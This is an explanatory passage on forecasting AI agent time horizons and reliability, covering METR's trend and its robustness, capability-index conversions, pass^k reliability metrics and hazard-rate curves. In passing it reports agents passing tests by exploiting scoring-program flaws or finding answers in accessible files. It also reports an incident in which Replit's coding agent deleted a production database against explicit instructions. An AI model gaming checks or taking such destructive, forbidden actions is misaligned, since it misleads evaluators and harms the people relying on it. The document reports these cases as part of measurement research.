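Even large errors in the level of the horizon change a forecast fairly little. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would lag by 3.3 doublings, delaying any milestone by 23 months with a doubling time of seven months, or 13 months with a doubling time of four. Errors in the slope matter more because they grow with the length of the forecast.

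The slope changes little when analysts treat the human times as uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, written in November 2026 by a user of the discussion site LessWrong (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated the trend to allow for small numbers of human attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The code is public, and AI wrote practically all of it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

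If METR's contractors are twice as fast as ordinary professionals on every task, correcting for it doubles every horizon, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length changes the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. If those engineers were twice as fast as the people who did the short tasks, the horizon would have doubled 8.7 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would be about 4 months instead of 4.5. That modest change would make forecast dates earlier.

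Nguyen and Fithian examined another METR assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. It moved the horizons of some models from GPT-4's generation outside METR's 95% intervals, but barely changed those of the strongest models. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect the choice of tasks more than improvement in the models. The flat stretch can't explain growth since 2025, because the leading models had already passed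 30 minutes.

None of this establishes how the trend will continue. Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI able to do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon. The existing data provide little evidence about when that would begin. There is good evidence that the time horizon has doubled about every four months in recent years, but the evidence that it will keep doing so is mostly that growth has not yet slowed.

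### Where the tasks run out

METR can estimate a 50% horizon only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent usually fails. By early 2026 the best models succeeded on so many of the long tasks that there were few failures to constrain the fitted curve at long task lengths.

The result of a single task can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 20 hours each, and β is 0.7. If an agent completes five, its 50% horizon is 20 hours. If it completes six, the formula gives 36 hours, and if it completes seven, 67 hours. A faulty scoring program for one task could therefore move the estimate from 20 hours to 36.

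METR's error margins, historically about a factor of two in each direction, widened in this way. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the first suite, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The value for Mythos is best read as a lower bound, so it can't show whether the trend sped up, slowed down or continued.

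The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos had exhausted the task suite only at the "arbitrary" 50% level, and that plenty of room remained at 80%. He is right that the 80% horizon was still within range; the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours for Mythos. But METR derives both horizons from one curve, so a shortage of difficult tasks also weakens the 80% estimate, though less. A forecaster who switches to the 80% series has some more time before the suite runs out, but should still expect wider error margins than the older part of the chart suggests.

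Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and near the top of the suite a few runs can change the result greatly. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and didn't consider them robust.

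METR also uses other tests. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five tasks to examine how much the model might speed up AI research. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new tests of public models, using longer tasks than its old suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. They keep the time horizon as a measure and also fit an index called the MCI.

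Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the new tasks are more often open-ended than the original ones and that METR estimates they would take people far longer. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which is evidence that the trend did not break once models reached the 16-hour limit.

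The results were much weaker on work that calls for judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

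Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, which suits tasks that a program can score. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If this explanation is right, the time horizon rises fastest on tasks that are easiest to put into a test suite.

Longer tasks extend the chart, but they also put more weight on its least certain part. Paying professionals to do even the old tasks was very expensive, so more of the human times have to be estimated as tasks get longer. An error that grows with task length can change the trend's slope. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that there is no reason to assume in advance that new, longer tasks will keep the same relation between human time and difficulty for AI. If difficulty rises slowly with human time beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes,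 a small improvement in the models would raise the horizon sharply, while if it rises steeply, the horizon would seem to stall.

If models produce no useful evaluation designs, their success curve for that kind of judgement task never reaches 50%, so there is no time horizon to plot. Forecasters can't extend a trend for such work until models begin to succeed at some of it.

### From a capability index to a horizon

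METR doesn't test every model, and its old suite can't give a precise value for the newest ones. Some forecasters fill the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Naam describes the rule of thumb they use: among the models METR measured, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. As a formula:

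new 80% horizon = old 80% horizon × 2^(gain in ECI / 5)

If the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, a model ten points above another should have a horizon four times as long. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two growth rates for the index, 14 points a year from Epoch and 16.4 from OpenAI's internal version. At those rates, the horizon would double every 4.3 or 3.7 months, respectively.

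Both figures are close to METR's four months, but this is weak confirmation because the index and the horizon rose over the same years. The close fit in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is weak confirmation for the same reason.

A better reason to expect the rule to work within the measured range comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who calculated an ability score for each model from its successes and failures on all of METR's tasks, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, this score matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizon has behaved like a general ability score expressed in human time, so it isn't surprising that another general ability score tracks it. It is uncertain how to convert ability into human time beyond the longest tasks, and more benchmark results can't settle that.

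Forecasters already use the rule for tasks at least as long as the longest in Time Horizon 1.1. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. At that length, small errors in the rule produce large errors in the forecast. If a model scores 15 points above one with a 4-hour horizon, its horizon is 32 hours at five points per doubling, but 54 hours at four points and 23 at six. It is also unclear whether a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point on Epoch's. Any mismatch between the two scales would build up quickly, because Anthropic's index has lately risen 1.9 times as fast as before (with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR estimate reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

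A single score also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Under the five-point rule, the overall scores imply that Astra's horizon is about 30% longer than Fable's. If the same rule held for the software scores, Astra's horizon would be about a third shorter. The software-based estimate is probably more accurate, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

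## Reliability as distinct from average success

Benchmark scores and time horizons are both based on average success rates, which can't distinguish the two 80% agents in the earlier example. Agent A always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, while agent B completes any task on four out of five attempts.

Pass@k and pass^k distinguish these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Researchers then average each measure over the tasks.

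| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (average success) | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Agent A is easier to leave unsupervised, provided the company can recognise the tasks A fails. Suppose 200 of the invoice company's 1,000 daily invoices are handwritten, and these are the ones A gets wrong. Clerks can process those by hand in about 17 hours and leave the other 800 to A. Agent B's 200 errors could be anywhere, so the clerks have to check all 1,000 invoices and redo the wrong ones, which takes about 33 hours.

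B is the better agent if checking its work takes almost no effort. A programmer whose automatic tests catch every wrong answer can run B until one passes, and will rarely need more than five attempts. The invoice company can't do this, because a payment to the wrong supplier has already gone out by the time anyone tries again.

A leading agent can have a higher average success rate than another but be less consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering in unfamiliar codebases, ran each agent five times on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so on only 9. A company that can't check the results might therefore prefer Astra despite its lower average.

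### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University circulated their study of agent reliability in February 2026 and published the final version later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control assess reliability, and found four dimensions that recur across these fields. They then devised twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

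| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Faults in its tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
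| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Outcome consistency on a single task is:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if its runs split evenly. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36.

The robustness metrics are ratios. For reworded instructions, the formula is:

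min(accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original ones, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.75.

The predictability metrics use the confidence that an agent reports after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 90% of the tasks for which it reports 90% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 80% every time and succeeds 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence gives no help in deciding which results to check. The Brier score reflects both qualities:

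1 − average of (c − y)²

In this formula c is the reported confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare but severe failures. They cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A success rate would count that as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

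The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. Another team had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. The group ran every task five times under identical conditions. It also tested the agents with five rewordings of each instruction, with altered data formats, and with faults injected into 20% of tool calls. A language model judged whether the agents had broken rules and how seriously.

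### Where reliability lagged

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose steadily in that time, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Two secondary accounts give figures for the February version. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by causaLens, which sells AI agents to businesses, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* column *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other, which he identifies as τ-bench. The study's own description suggests that the one-seventh figure is instead for GAIA, which matches causaLens' figures.

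Consistency and discrimination lagged most. Agents that could complete a task often failed on another attempt under identical conditions. They tended to choose the same kinds of action, but in a different order. Recent models are much better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their average success. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they had failed, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models.

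The other metrics look better. Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats so well that they had little room to improve, although rewording the instructions still lowered many agents' accuracy. The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows the results for the same 15 agents. It has added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 since the February version, but does not yet include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus 5 model. All four additions were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

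The group also corrected two mistakes. Its original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a file they could open or on websites. The group reports that the general trend held after both corrections.

### Succeeding every time, from 2024 to 2026

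*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. GPT-4o, then one of the best models for this kind of work, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a benchmark of similar design, with each model attempting every task 20 times. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. An agent talks to a simulated user and changes company records, and it passes only if it makes every required change and no others. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions, so someone watching only the conversation could have mistaken them for successes.

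| Model | Average success | pass^20 | Share of average kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 25% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 differ by one point in average success but by 29 points in pass^20. If Astra had the same 58% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.002%. Its actual pass^20 is far higher, so it is much closer to agent A than to agent B. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to B, since it completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

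From GPT-5.2 to the later GPT-6 Astra, average success rose by 12 points and pass^20 rose by 35. Consistent success therefore grew faster than average success on these tasks, the opposite of what the Princeton group found. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but both attempted the same tasks, so differences between benchmarks can't explain the gain.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) also finds that the leading models are consistent. It tested 19 models on 467 tasks that require long chains of dependent requests to other software. The leading models scored 1.8 to 3.8 points lower on pass^5, which requires success in all five attempts, than on average success. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower, but the older GPT-5 mini scored only 14.6 points lower, so newer models aren't always more consistent. Even the weakest model completed 85% of the tasks at least once in five attempts,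 so the ranking mostly reflects how consistently each model succeeds.

Agents were less consistent on some other tests. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers programming work beyond fixing reported bugs, agents' scores were two to three times higher when one success in three attempts was enough (pass@3) than when all three had to succeed (pass^3). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a version of Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent completed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. On a set of 50 tasks that several models repeated, results varied between runs on 46% of tasks for Sonnet and 18% for OpenAI's Sol.

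### Whether capability trends forecast reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that "improving capability does not automatically improve reliability". They expect reliability to keep holding back deployment unless developers work on it as a separate goal. They don't think agents based on large language models are "on track" to become accurate enough for reliability to stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work.

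Marcus makes a related objection to METR's time horizon. He writes that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". He adds that because nobody has data at 95% or 99% success, nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

He is right that a company can't rely on an agent just because its 50% horizon is long. But Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs showed that an agent with a 50% success rate on METR's tasks seldom has an even chance on each one. An agent at its 50% horizon is therefore more like agent A, in that it dependably completes some tasks of that length and dependably fails at others.

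A company can use such an agent only if it can tell these tasks apart, and the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. The most accurate agent in the Princeton tracker succeeds 80% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, which is barely better than guessing and tied for the lowest of the 15 agents. This supports Marcus's objection better than the 50% figure does.

On newer benchmarks, reliability grew more slowly than accuracy on GAIA but faster on Li and colleagues' business tasks, so the results don't support the stronger claim that reliability always lags. A forecast of reliability based only on the trend in average success could therefore be too high or too low.

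### How much depends on the metrics

Outcome consistency is as high for dependable failure as for dependable success. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64. If its success rate improves to 50%, its score falls to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. An improving agent can therefore seem to become less reliable as its success rate rises toward 50%.

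The tracker shows signs of this. Its weakest agent, with 17% accuracy, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The ten agents with accuracy between 28% and 71% score lower, from 0.55 to 0.73, with no clear trend. The four above 74% score between 0.81 and 0.87. A straight line fitted to all 15 would understate the recent improvement.

This may also explain why the Princeton group found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones, while *APIFlow-Bench* found them much less consistent. A task that a model fails every time scores zero on pass^k.

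It is reasonable to count consistent failure as reliable, because a company can plan around it. But a forecaster who wants to know when agents will succeed dependably should use pass^k.

A more basic objection is that reliability is redundant, because a sufficiently accurate agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, and agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Astra and Kimi K3 do.

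Still, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy and the overall reliability score have a correlation of 0.92, but the score rises by only about 0.026 for every ten points of accuracy.

Part of even that rise follows automatically from higher accuracy. The predictability component equals the Brier score for every agent in the tracker, and an agent that always reports full confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Such an agent would get a better reliability score if it succeeded more often, even if it got no better at recognising its failures. Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the least and the most accurate agent, whose overall consistency scores are 0.72 and 0.77. The finding that consistency has improved little is therefore stronger than the correlation suggests.

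An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, criticises the February version for weighting its metrics equally. For example, harmful errors matter more to a bank than uneven running costs. The reviewer also suspects that some metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice.

The reviewer and the Princeton group both acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of the work agents might do. The airline test also has only 26 tasks, so an 80% success rate has a standard error of about 8 points from the choice of tasks alone. The group tested only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different one might have made the same models more or less consistent.

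### Whether slow progress means a distant threshold

A small slope doesn't by itself mean agents will take long to become reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that their trend, extended as a straight line, reaches 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

Like the forecasts of benchmark scores, the reliability scores are too coarse to separate 99% success from 99.9%. An agent that succeeds on every task 99% of the time scores 0.960 for outcome consistency, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 0.996. The group estimated its scores from five runs per task, which is far too few to detect this difference, so a trend line through the scores can't show how close agents are to a useful threshold, whatever its slope.

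It is also unclear how people would score. The Princeton study compares agents with one another and with an ideal score of 1, but not with the workers they might replace. People remember tasks they have already done, so a human pass^20 would have to come from 20 different people. If 20 clerks each had a 95% chance of handling a difficult case correctly, the chance that all of them did would be only 36%. A pass^20 of 47% may therefore sound worse than it is, although Astra's average success of 58% is far below the clerks' 95%.

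Companies manage with imperfect clerks partly because clerks ask for help when they are unsure. Discrimination measures something close to that ability, and human scores on the same tasks would show whether people are better at it.

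## From succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always

METR reports how long a task can be before an agent fails half the time, or one time in five. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know the length at which it fails once in a hundred attempts, or once in a thousand. Nobody has measured that for long tasks, so forecasters calculate it from METR's figures by assuming how success falls as tasks get longer. For one leading model, common assumptions give dates more than two years apart for an agent that completes eight-hour tasks 99% of the time.

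### A constant chance of failure

The simplest assumption is that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Statisticians call this chance of failure per unit of time the hazard rate. Time here means human working time, as it does for METR's horizons.

Suppose an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time. With a constant hazard, a two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row, so the agent completes it 25% of the time, and a three-hour task 12.5% of the time. In general:

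S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives:

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 of it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this formula fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, while using one constant per model instead of two. He suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them usually means failing the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do a one-day task is less likely to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

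Under the model, if the hazard halves every four months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every four months. The 99% horizon then reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon does, and each further "nine" of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 13 months. Using the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, Ord estimated about four years for the 99% horizon and two years for each further nine.

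METR's own data don't fit the constant-hazard model very well. Under that model, 80% horizons should be about 3 times shorter than 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of METR's original paper, found them 4 to 6 times shorter. Human results fit even less well. In METR's tests, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict success on 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6%, but that is the figure for 6-hour tasks.)

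### A hazard that changes

Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a second constant, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k = 1 and rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but their k was no different.

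These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more success on longer tasks and less on shorter ones. This hurts anyone who needs 99% reliability, because agents are that reliable only on short tasks. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard.

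The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, is a third candidate. Hamilton compared it with the Weibull on 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates from 20% to 80%, where most of the information is, and diverge near 100%. Ord notes that in these fits the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

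A curve that is accurate for middling success rates can still give absurd predictions for rates near 100%. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half predicts that people complete 22% of 12-hour tasks, which is close to what METR observed. But it also implies that people fail 1% of tasks that take them 0.06 seconds.

### One model, three curves

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how much the choice of curve matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. It also gives an adjusted 80% horizon of 76 minutes, which it describes as 9% higher than the original, so the original is about 70 minutes. The log-logistic and Weibull curves below pass through both the 50% horizon and the original 80% horizon. The constant-hazard curve has only one constant, so it passes through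 only the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Eight-hour tasks at 99% | Eight-hour tasks at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 51 minutes | 10 minutes | 22 months | 35 months |
| Log-logistic (β = 0.60) | 70 minutes | 19 seconds | 42 months | 65 months |
| Weibull (k = 0.49) | 70 minutes | 7 seconds | 48 months | 75 months |

The last two columns give the number of months from February 2026, assuming that horizons double every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same. On those assumptions, an agent would reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks in December 2027, August 2029 or February 2030.

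All of these dates extrapolate beyond anything METR has measured. The log-logistic and Weibull curves differ less here than in Ord's comparison because they pass through the same two points. The constant-hazard date is the least credible, since that curve puts the 80% horizon more than three times too high. That seems to leave 2029 or 2030, but the 80% horizon depends partly on how METR fits its curve.

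### The influence of easy tasks

Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures distort the fit of a log-logistic curve. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of one-minute tasks, but the agent succeeds on only 90%. The fitting procedure penalizes this gap so heavily that it flattens the whole curve to reduce it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

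METR measured the effect by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. On a log-logistic curve through these two values, the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes instead of 19 seconds, and it reaches eight hours after 28 months instead of 42. Failures on these short tasks therefore add 14 months to the forecast. Some of them presumably reflect real carelessness, which an employer would want to count.

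METR also compared about a dozen fitting methods by how well they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise. For this curve, METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. Its 99% horizon is then about 2 minutes, and the wait for a 99% horizon of eight hours is 31 months.

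Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A task recorded as ten minutes may really take half an hour, and an agent that fails it is then marked as failing a ten-minute task. METR's rough correction gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which put the 99% horizon at a little over a minute and the wait at 35 months. METR stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

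If the log-logistic shape is right, 42 months is probably too pessimistic, and roughly 28 to 35 is easier to defend. But another version of METR's curve caps success at 99.5% however short the task, on the grounds that people slip on between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. This version predicted the left-out results about as well as METR's standard curve. An agent with such a cap has no 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon becomes. Its developers would have to make it slip less often, and a trend in task length doesn't show how quickly they are doing that.

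### Whether the 99% horizon is growing

The timetable also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, so that the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon. Some evidence supports this. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Hamilton's estimates of k also changed little as models improved.

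More recent fits are less encouraging. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted log-logistic curves to METR's results on its current task suite. The 99% horizons below follow from those curves. Zhao's 50% horizons differ from METR's because the methods differ somewhat.

| Model, in order of release | 50% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 3 hours 8 minutes | 70 seconds |
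| GPT-5 | 4 hours 1 minute | 44 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 57 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 hours 9 minutes | 63 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 4 minutes | 20 seconds |

Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than tripled, but the implied 99% horizon didn't grow. Taken at face value, this would mean that agents made no progress toward near-certain success during that year.

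These models' flatter curves may be misleading, because they are the ones most easily flattened by a few failures on easy tasks and a shortage of very long tasks. If the steepness is the same for all models, as METR's comparison of fitting methods suggests, the 99% horizon has grown at the same rate as the 50% horizon. But that comparison mostly tests how well the curves predict middling success rates, so it can't confirm steady growth at 99%. A forecast that gives a date for 99% success depends more on whether the steepness is the same across models than on whether the doubling time is four months or five.

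Direct measurement would need far more tasks than METR's suite, which has fewer than 300. Even on 300 unrelated tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would have no failures about 5% of the time. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks, where an agent might fail once in 10,000 attempts, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

### A dispute about the 80% horizon

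METR does report an 80% horizon, but Moss claims in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates even that by roughly a factor of ten.

Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, yet complete far fewer than 80% of all one-hour tasks, because the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Moss calls success on a task of average difficulty typical success, and success across all tasks of a given length marginal success. An employer who hands over whatever tasks come in needs to know the marginal rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Moss estimates 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for a random task. For the best models of early 2026, the marginal figure is about 6 minutes.

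The distinction is sound, but METR's curve doesn't have the flaw that Moss describes. In the replies to the post, people who work on METR's estimates pointed out that METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, hard and easy, so the curve already comes close to marginal success. Moss appears to have accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figures typical, without endorsing METR's method. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, using only tasks that people had been timed on, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

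The most likely reason for the gap is that Moss's model treats every human completion time as exact. For some tasks, METR has only an expert's estimate, and the model counts errors in those estimates as differences in difficulty. This makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do.

A simpler calculation also supports METR's estimate. METR's note on modelling assumptions includes a local average, which tracks the observed success rate on tasks of similar length without assuming any particular curve. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, almost the same as METR's 70. If the agent failed much more than 20% of randomly chosen tasks of that length, the local average should have shown it.

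Even if Moss were right, the predicted dates would be a year or two later. In the version of the model with steady exponential growth, using marginal instead of typical success moves the date when agents first reach 80% success on month-long tasks from February 2029 to October 2030.

### Why one curve can't show how agents fail

Success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, and Hamilton and Ord infer from this that an agent's hazard falls as it works on a task. Zhao shows that this doesn't follow, because differences in risk between tasks can produce the same pattern on their own.

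Suppose half of an agent's tasks are safe, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are risky, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within every task.

| Task length | Safe tasks | Risky tasks | Average | Constant hazard fitted at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 50% | under 0.01% | 25% | 0.6% |

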